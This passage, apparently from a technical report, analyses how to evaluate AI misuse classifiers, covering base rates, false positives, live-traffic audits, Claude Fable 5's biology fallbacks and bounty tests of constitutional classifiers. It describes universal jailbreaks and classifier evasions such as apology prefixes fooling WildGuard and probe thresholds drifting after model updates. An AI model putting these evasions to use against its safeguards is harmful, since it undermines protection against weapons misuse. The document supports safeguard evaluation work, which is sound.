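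A test set with few harmful prompts allows only a rough comparison between a classifier and flagging everything. If a classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful test prompts, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. At the example's prevalence and false positive rate, the cost ratio above which flagging everything is better could then be anywhere from about 57,000 to 204,000. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful prompts, a developer needs to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses.

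These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Google DeepMind lists 17,108 jailbreak prompts, but they come from applying a list of tricks to fewer than 1,000 original attacks. A classifier that fails on one disguised version of an attack may well fail on the others, so the set provides less information than 17,108 independent prompts would. A developer would learn more about how a classifier handles new attacks from 1,000 more original attacks than from another 17,000 disguised versions.

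### Ordinary prompts and hard negatives

A false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of short hard negatives. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the hard negatives, the overall rate would be 0.44%, and that 1% would account for about a third of the false flags. Security professionals would bear much of the harm, even if the overall rate looked low.

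The hard-negative rate is more relevant for a policy that covers only security questions. If one such question in 100 is harmful, and Flash has a hard-negative rate of 14.1% and a true positive rate of 91.4%, as it does on short attacks, it would be worth using at cost ratios from about 15 to 990. Above that, refusing all security questions would be better, although over a developer's whole traffic Flash would beat refusing everything at ratios far above 990.

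*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against scams and impersonation, makes a similar distinction. It recommends pairing each attack with a harmless case that shares its surface features, such as urgency or a request for money, but warns that error rates may be worse on deliberately difficult cases than on typical traffic. It therefore recommends calculating precision from error rates that reflect the traffic, and reporting it for a range of plausible prevalences.

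A good score on hard attacks doesn't imply a good score on hard negatives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, in which text from a website or a file contains instructions meant to hijack a model. Its 872 hard negatives from outside sources use the vocabulary of computer security without trying to override any instructions. The detectors gave the ones they wrongly flagged a probability near 1 of being attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also miss many real attacks. F1 on the ordinary test set barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, so it was of little use for detecting the problem.

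In *Exstill* (2026), two guard models score within a point of each other on detecting harm, but one wrongly flags 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the other flags more than twice as many.

Averaging over many kinds of harmless prompt can also hide errors on everyday ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the HERALD classifier passes an average of 98.6% to 98.9% of prompts across seven harmless test sets, depending on which model it runs on. It passes every programming and mathematics prompt in two of the sets, but wrongly flags 2.9% to 6.1% of prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Alpaca is probably closer than school mathematics to what people ask a chatbot. If one in 10,000 prompts is harmful, a false positive rate of 2.9% makes the classifier worse than never-flag at any cost ratio below about 290, even if it catches every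 harmful prompt.

### Wrong labels

When harm is rare, a few wrong labels can distort a measured false positive rate. Suppose a developer takes 30,000 requests from real traffic, assumes they are all harmless, and runs the invented classifier on them. About three are actually harmful, and the classifier will flag most of these. Even if it flagged no harmless requests, its measured false positive rate would be about 0.009%. Experts can correct this error by checking only the few requests that the classifier flagged.

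Wrong labels among the prompts labelled harmful are more troublesome. If 5% of these prompts are actually harmless, a classifier that makes no errors will appear to have a true positive rate of 95%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the developer would conclude that always-flag is better above a cost ratio of about 200,000, though always-flag is never better than a perfect classifier. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful prompts, the developer needs a test set in which well under 1% of the prompts labelled harmful are mislabelled. Experts would have to check every miss, and they may disagree about borderline cases.

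Rewriting a harmful prompt can make its label wrong by removing the harm. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses in their tests. To check whether the attacks rewritten as stories were still dangerous, they had a model compare Gemini's answer with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. They counted an attack as a success only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful.

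Labels for what a model does can be wrong too. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with the refusals that 15 language models give without any classifier. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Probes that read the activations just before the answer caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. But the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they counted some hedged replies and differently worded refusals as answers. Part of the probes' advantage came from these replies.

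The comparison also shows that the model can refuse harmful requests even when the classifier flags nothing. If the model would refuse 32 of the 100 harmful requests in the example, the classifier can prevent at most 68 harmful answers. Catching 90 of the 100 is less useful if the model would have refused many of those 90 anyway. To measure this overlap, the developer has to run the model on the test prompts as well as the classifier.

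A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled data. Feng and colleagues examined WildGuardMix, a training set with 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of these responses are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on them can learn to treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety. When the researchers added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of harmful responses, WildGuard-7B stopped flagging more than half of those it had previously flagged. Inserting neutral sentences had almost no effect. A test set built like the training data would not reveal this weakness, because it would contain no harmful responses that begin with a refusal.

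### Reporting catches at a fixed false positive rate

Some researchers avoid F1 by fixing the false positive rate and reporting the true positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this because misuse is rare in real use but not in its benchmark. It allows monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a monitor that catches every harmful one and uses the whole allowance beats never-flag only when the cost ratio is above about 1,000. *PIDS-Bench* also uses a 10% target for its diagnosis, and describes it as more permissive than many applications would accept.

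In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) limit the false positive rate to a stricter 1%, still ten times the invented classifier's rate. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer or further-trained version without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the example's prevalence, a probe with the higher rate would be worse than never-flag at any cost ratio below about 1,500, even if it caught every harmful request.

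The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a developer who checked only this measure after an update would have missed the change.

In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1% without new labels. This works only if the stored prompts resemble current traffic. To learn how many harmful requests the probe now catches, the developer still has to run it again on labelled harmful prompts.

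## Observations of deployed systems

Live traffic can show how common harmful requests are in real use, which a test set can't. But it arrives without labels, and reviewers can usually read only the requests that the classifier flagged. They can fairly easily learn whether a deployed classifier beats flagging nothing, but will find it very hard to learn whether it beats flagging everything.

### What a flag rate implies

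The share of all requests that a classifier flags is

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Anthropic has reported a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic for its two-stage design, or 500 flags per million requests. Even if every flag were false, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. A test set would need about 6,000 harmless prompts, none of them flagged, to give the same assurance. But the flag rate does not determine the prevalence of harmful requests or the true positive rate. For example, all four situations below produce 500 flags per million requests.

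| Harmful requests per million | True positive rate | Catches | False flags | Useful range of cost ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 499 | 555 to 9,995,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 410 | 4.6 to 99,950 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 490 | 49 to 11,100 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 0 | 0 to 221 |

At a cost ratio of 50,000, the developer should use the classifier in the first two situations and flag everything in the other two.

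A developer who trusts the error rates from a test set could rearrange the formula to find the prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the running example, the flag rate of 0.109% gives the correct prevalence of 0.01%. But with a measured false positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.021%, and with 0.11% it would give a negative prevalence. False positive rates can differ more than tenfold between kinds of harmless prompt, as they did in Google DeepMind's tests, so this method doesn't work for rare harms.

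### Reading the flagged requests

Reading the flagged requests is much more informative than counting them. In the example, reviewers would find about 11 false flags for each catch, so the classifier beats never flagging if a missed harmful request is more than about 11 times as bad as a false flag. The developer can make that comparison without knowing the prevalence or either error rate. Reviewers would also find 90 catches, so the prevalence must be at least 90 in a million requests.

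A developer with too many flags to read can sample them. A random 300 of the 1,090 would contain about 25 harmful requests, enough to estimate that the break-even cost ratio is between about 7 and 17.

### Searching for misses

The comparison with always-flag depends on the 998,910 unflagged requests, which include the ten misses. A developer who read 10,000 of these at random would most likely find no misses. That result would be compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.03% among unflagged requests, or about 300 misses, and so with a true positive rate as low as 23%. The developer would have to read about 260,000 unflagged requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses.

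An audit can improve on this by reading a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the developer divides the unflagged requests into three bands by score:

| Score band | Requests | Misses (unknown to the developer) | Share read | Requests read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 8,910 | 7 | 1 in 2 | 4,455 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 2 | 1 in 30 | 3,000 |
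| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 1 in 300 | 3,000 |

Each miss that reviewers find counts as 2, 30 or 300 misses, depending on its band. If they choose requests at random within each band, these weights give the right total on average. A typical audit would find three or four misses, all in the top band, and estimate a total of six or eight.

The estimate is still very uncertain. If reviewers read a share *s* of a band, each miss in that band adds (1−*s*)/*s* to the variance of the estimated total. The seven misses in the top band add 7 in total, the two in the middle band add 58, and the one in the low band adds 299. The standard error is about 19 misses, compared with 31 if the reviewers had read the same number of requests at random. If all ten misses had been in the top band, the standard error would have been about 3.

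Sampling by score works well only if the requests the classifier missed scored just below the flagging threshold. A well-disguised attack may score much lower. Finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 low-scoring requests is compatible with up to 900 misses in that score band. The true positive rate could then be as low as 9%, and flagging everything would be better than using the classifier at any cost ratio above about 1,100.

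A second detector that works differently can help find harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the second detector finds 50 harmful requests and the classifier had flagged 45 of them, the classifier's estimated true positive rate is 90%. If the classifier caught 90 harmful requests in total, dividing 90 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 harmful requests overall. This assumes that the two detectors err independently. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the estimated true positive rate will be too high and the estimated prevalence too low.

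Anthropic has used a second detector on live traffic since June 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude models assess each conversation for harm right after answering. The assessment can send a conversation for investigation but doesn't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, it finds 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that costs more to run, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

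These percentages measure how often two detectors agree, not what share of harmful conversations either one catches. Suppose the more expensive classifier makes no false flags but misses a fifth of the harmful conversations. The self-assessment's true positive rate could then be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of that fifth it catches. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about 128 false flags for every harmful conversation caught. That would be a lot of needless refusals if the system refused everything it flagged, but it may be tolerable if the system only lists conversations for further checks.

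### An audit of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic carried out a much larger audit after a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated around 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic had to use the raw transcripts.

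It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use (useful for both good and harm).

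The Next Web doesn't report how often Sonnet 5 misses real misuse, so it is unclear how reassuring this result is. If the model had a 50% chance of flagging each misuse transcript, finding none among the 62 flagged transcripts would be compatible with up to four in the whole set. If the chance was 10%, it would be compatible with up to 28. Either result is much more informative than reading 62 transcripts at random.

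The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. Anthropic acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person, for instance as a red-teamer. The audit found no misuse in a random 30 of the 378, but up to about 34 of the 378 could still have involved some. It also provides little evidence of how common misuse is among the public, since these people were paid to use the model.

An audit like this is possible only if the developer still has the transcripts. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and to identify false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the company's newer system for businesses, which stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This protects privacy, but Anthropic's reviewers will have less traffic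 to sample.

### What developers publish about prevalence

Developers often publish counts of harmful use without the total traffic needed to calculate prevalence. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for violations of all kinds. From January to June 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Adding the classifier caught new material that matching alone would have missed. Neither count includes material that both methods missed.

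One published rate covers a different kind of harm. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was undermining users' judgement. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports that about one conversation in 1,300 involved "reality distortion", in which users come to believe false information from the model. Orland's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* (2026) more cautiously describes the analysis as a study of the potential for such patterns.

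The denominator includes ordinary conversations, so the figure is closer to a true prevalence than a count of bans is. But one in 1,300 is only 0.077%, so if the method wrongly labelled 0.05% of ordinary conversations, about two-thirds of the reported cases would be false. The figure also measures what the model did to its users, not how many of them asked for something dangerous.

OpenAI describes false flags in biology only qualitatively, acknowledging in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The Google DeepMind results in the previous section come from test sets, so they don't provide a live flag rate or prevalence either.

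### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. Classifiers checked for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

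The fallback covered nearly all biology requests. The launch announcement described it as applying to most biology and chemistry requests, while the developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), referred to "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, confirmed that the company had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

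Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted so narrow a filter because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That virus is used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

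Good and bad intent are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to accept many false positives in the meantime because misuse could be catastrophic.

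This was close to always-flag within one domain. The classifier only had to recognise biology, which is much easier than recognising a malicious biologist, so a convincing cover story would not have helped an attacker whose request was still obviously about viruses. The policy was less drastic than refusing all biology questions, because users still got an answer from Opus 4.8. If switching to the weaker model prevents most of the harm, switching everyone is justified at a lower cost ratio than refusing everyone.

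The model was unavailable for part of the early summer. HLTH (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had restored access after temporary restrictions under US export controls. HLTH said the restrictions followed an Amazon research report on ways to bypass the safeguards.

### Measurements by outsiders

Several testing organisations recorded how often Fable 5 fell back or refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects most of their results. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* adds a small unsigned test.

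| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share that fell back or was refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | About 35% |
| Unsigned test | 120 multiple-choice questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These results are compatible because the mix of subjects differs so much. Vals AI also published two scores for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when a block counted as a failure, so at least 38% of the questions must have been blocked. Professional testers had good reason to measure this carefully, since the fallbacks affected their rankings, but their questions are harder and more scientific than most people's.

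The unsigned test shows most clearly how blocking varied by subject. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the test, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the questions or the software.

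The test used only 15 questions per subject, so it supports its broad conclusion better than its detailed findings. Blocking all 15 questions in a subject implies a block rate of at least 82% for similar questions. The difference between school biology and virology, presented as a main result, could easily be chance. The absence of false positives in unrelated subjects is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

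The test also found no blocks among 15 computer security questions, whereas Vals AI reported that nearly 100% of requests in that field were blocked. One likely explanation is that the classifier targeted hacking tasks, while the 15 questions only tested textbook knowledge. If so, Fable 5 came close to flagging everything in biology, but not in computer security as a whole.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

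Complaints are also one-sided, because people object when their harmless requests are blocked, but no one reports that a classifier failed to stop their harmful ones. A developer who adjusts a threshold in response to complaints will tend to lower the false positive rate without finding out how the miss rate changes.

### What an average over sessions hides

A classifier can flag fewer than 5% of sessions and still flag every biologist. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 sessions concern biology and all of them fall back. If another 2,500 sessions fall back for other reasons, the overall rate is 4.5%. Biologists never get the model they are paying for, even though the average user rarely notices the classifier. The rate can also fall without any improvement in the classifier, because biologists who leave are no longer counted.

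We also can't compare a rate per session with a rate per request without knowing how long the sessions are. If the invented classifier's false flags were independent, its 0.1% false positive rate would mean that it wrongly flagged at least one request in 4.9% of 50-request sessions. One flag can also affect many requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help article on the later Opus 5 and 5.5 models, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

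Outsiders can easily undercount these cases. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that once a conversation is on the fallback model, later answers are not marked to show the switch. A developer has to check the usage record for each answer to see which model wrote it.

### The August retraining and later changes

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an updated classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Its staff had rewritten the rules for allowed and blocked content, asked experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

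A biologist can therefore learn little from the reduction. In the example with 2,000 biology sessions, an 85% cut leaves 300 fallbacks, and the overall rate falls from 4.5% to 2.8%. If professional researchers make up 200 of the 2,000 sessions, all 200 could still fall back. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it restated the 85% as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than a cut in all biology fallbacks.

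A developer can reduce false flags by training a better classifier, raising the threshold or allowing more kinds of request, but only a better classifier does so without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic attributes the August improvement to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more finely. It says it checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. It reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in September, partly because a policy change let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities.

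The unreported number of missed harmful requests matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of every million biology requests are harmful, all million fell back at launch, and the new classifier lets through 85% of the harmless ones. That gives about 850,000 better answers per missed harmful request if the classifier misses one, but only 85,000 if it misses ten. An announcement would report 85% fewer fallbacks in either case.

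The latest figures, for Fable 5.2, come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), published on 10 November. In Anthropic's early testing, this version had about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. If the 40% comes on top of the earlier 85%, biology blocks are down by about 91% since the launch. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and they still block most biology research tasks.

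### What counts as a false positive

Developers and biologists may also disagree about which flags are mistakes. Anthropic's August post defines a false positive as a flag on content that its rules don't cover, and those rules cover dual-use research. A flag on a vaccine researcher's virology question is therefore correct under the policy, even though the researcher is harmless.

This may explain why the Anthropic help article, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, surprisingly lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic now charges for requests that classifiers in the categories with the lowest rates block before any output, which it did not do when Fable 5 launched. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

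Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 virology requests, 999 from legitimate researchers and one from an attacker. None of these is a false positive under the policy's definition, but 999 are when comparing the classifier with always-flag and never-flag, because each of those researchers lost something and no one was safer for it. A published false positive rate can be used in the break-even formulas only if "harmless" means that the request would have done no harm.

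### Verified access

Anthropic eventually began vetting biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved organisations can use the Mythos models, which are the same as the Fable models but have more permissive safeguards. A Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. These programmes divide traffic into groups with different rates of harmful requests, so the developer can choose a separate policy for each.

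If verified users send half of the million requests in the running example, and only one in 1,000,000 of their requests is harmful, then nearly all the harmful requests come from unverified users.

| | Everyone together | Verified users | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmful requests, on average | 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Useful range of cost ratios | 11 to 99,890 | 1,111 to 9,989,990 | 5.6 to 50,190 |

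At a cost ratio of 500, the developer should run the classifier on unverified users and flag nothing from verified ones. At 60,000, it should flag everything from unverified users and run the classifier only on verified ones. A developer who couldn't tell the groups apart would run the classifier on everyone at that ratio, with a loss equivalent to about 601,000 false flags. Treating the groups separately reduces this to about 503,000. Besides sparing honest scientists, verification makes it worthwhile to flag everything from unverified users at this ratio.

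Anthropic's policy for professional biology closely resembles the policy for a ratio of 60,000. In June it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards entirely for a small number of researchers. By September it was instead offering them safeguards designed for professional research. The change is reasonable if the harm is grave enough, because above a ratio of 1,111 even a group with one harmful request in a million is better off with the invented classifier than with none.

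In June Anthropic expected some researchers to join the programme within weeks, but at the start of September it had enrolled only its first participants and had not opened enrolment to scientists in general. Anthropic told scientists that those working in biology and chemistry remained limited to its Opus models in the meantime. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life sciences researchers and security teams to apply. OpenAI limits its special access programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their governance and safety before granting access.

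Developers cannot easily check the assumption that harmful requests are rare among verified users. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000,000 would take 3,000,000 labelled requests with no harmful ones. A single stolen account sending 50 harmful requests would raise the prevalence among the 500,000 verified requests to about one in 10,000. The Next Web describes a similar failure in which a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content.

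Developers can also trust accounts to different degrees. Anthropic says that work on its safeguards includes factoring in "a range of account trust signals". If an account's history lowers the odds of harm by a factor of 100, the classifier needs evidence 100 times as strong to justify a flag. This prevents many false flags on long-standing customers, but it gives attackers a reason to buy an old account or spend a few months making harmless requests.

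## Tests against people trying to get past the classifier

A true positive rate measured on fixed prompts may fall once people learn what the classifier blocks. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it, open another account or move to another model. Developers test how hard a classifier is to get past by paying people to attack it. These tests measure hours of work and count successful attacks, and neither figure fits into the break-even formulas without further assumptions.

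### Why the true positive rate changes

Research on strategic classification studies people who spend effort or money to change a classifier's input and get the decision they want. Most of this work, according to *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), models a game in which the decision-maker publishes a classifier and everyone else then chooses their best response to it. A developer who picks a threshold from last month's ROC curve ignores that response. If attackers rewrite the requests that scored above the threshold, the classifier will catch fewer harmful requests than the curve predicts.

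*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) separates how such changes alter the classifier's input from how they can alter the correct answer. As with Google DeepMind's rewritten attacks, a request that an attacker waters down until it gets through may no longer be harmful, in which case letting it through is not a mistake.

### Anthropic's first study

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a human test and an automated test, each on a different system. In both, a language model generated the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed.

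For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on the great majority of questions in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

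None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine met that standard on more than six questions. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so the choice of questions strongly affects the result.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. If that were its false positive rate in the running example, it would do worse than never-flag at any cost ratio below about 4,400, even if it caught every harmful request. The human test shows how well a classifier can resist attack when its developer accepts far more refusals than users would.

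The automated test used a later system, which guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post on the study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant.

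The model refused 14% of these attacks on its own, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked (1 − 4.4/86). With that as the true positive rate and 0.38% as the false positive rate, the useful range in the example's traffic is about 40 to 195,000. This assumes that real attacks resemble the synthetic prompts. Some of those prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but none came from a person who could see this system's responses and try again.

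In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One person can completely defeat a system like this within a week even if it stops 95% of prepared attacks.

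The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker can spend more than a week.

### Four systems compared

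*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four systems, including the two-stage design with a probe. It counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Live traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
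| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, which normally means a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it.

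The saving in computation is large and easy to measure. The evidence that the last system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, the last would still have had one or none of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The systems tested also guarded different models. Before testing the two-stage systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems look worse than they are.

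The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the last system's rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's, using the 0.38-point rise from the 2025 study as the original figure. But the comparable system in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the last system's rate is just under a third lower than that. The two systems in between had lower rates than the last one.

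The results also depend on who attacks. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### From vulnerabilities to a true positive rate

A vulnerability is a method that its finder, and anyone they share it with, can use repeatedly, so finding one in 198,000 attempts does not mean the miss rate is 0.0005%. Combined with the invented classifier's false positive rate, that miss rate would wrongly imply that the classifier beats flagging everything at any cost ratio below about two billion. The count also leaves out attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer.

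For the denominator, Cunningham and colleagues counted every query from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This is not a count of harmful requests either, because such a user could have sent many harmless messages while working out an attack.

To convert vulnerabilities into a true positive rate, a developer needs to know how many people will attack, how long they will persist, how their success grows with effort, and what they will do with a working attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine these. Paid attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each attacker gets over time. The developer then uses these records to estimate *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

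Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day. Reaching request *r* takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice is then equally far along:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of causing the harm after *t* days of work. If *n* people try each year, a success does damage *D* on average, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, the expected damage per year is

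$$n\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that a harmful project takes 20 days with an unguarded model and always succeeds if finished. Each year, 50 people are willing to spend 20 days on it, but only ten of them are willing to spend 80. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, ten people finish instead of 50, so the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. This 80% takes the place of the true positive rate in the break-even formulas. If someone then publishes a working attack that takes a day to learn, nearly all 50 will finish, and the safeguards will prevent almost none of the harm.

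For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release and to include searching for attacks that others are sharing or selling. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears. However, a month would be too slow if someone could do great harm in a few days.

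The paper calls its model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that attack tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

### Repeated attempts

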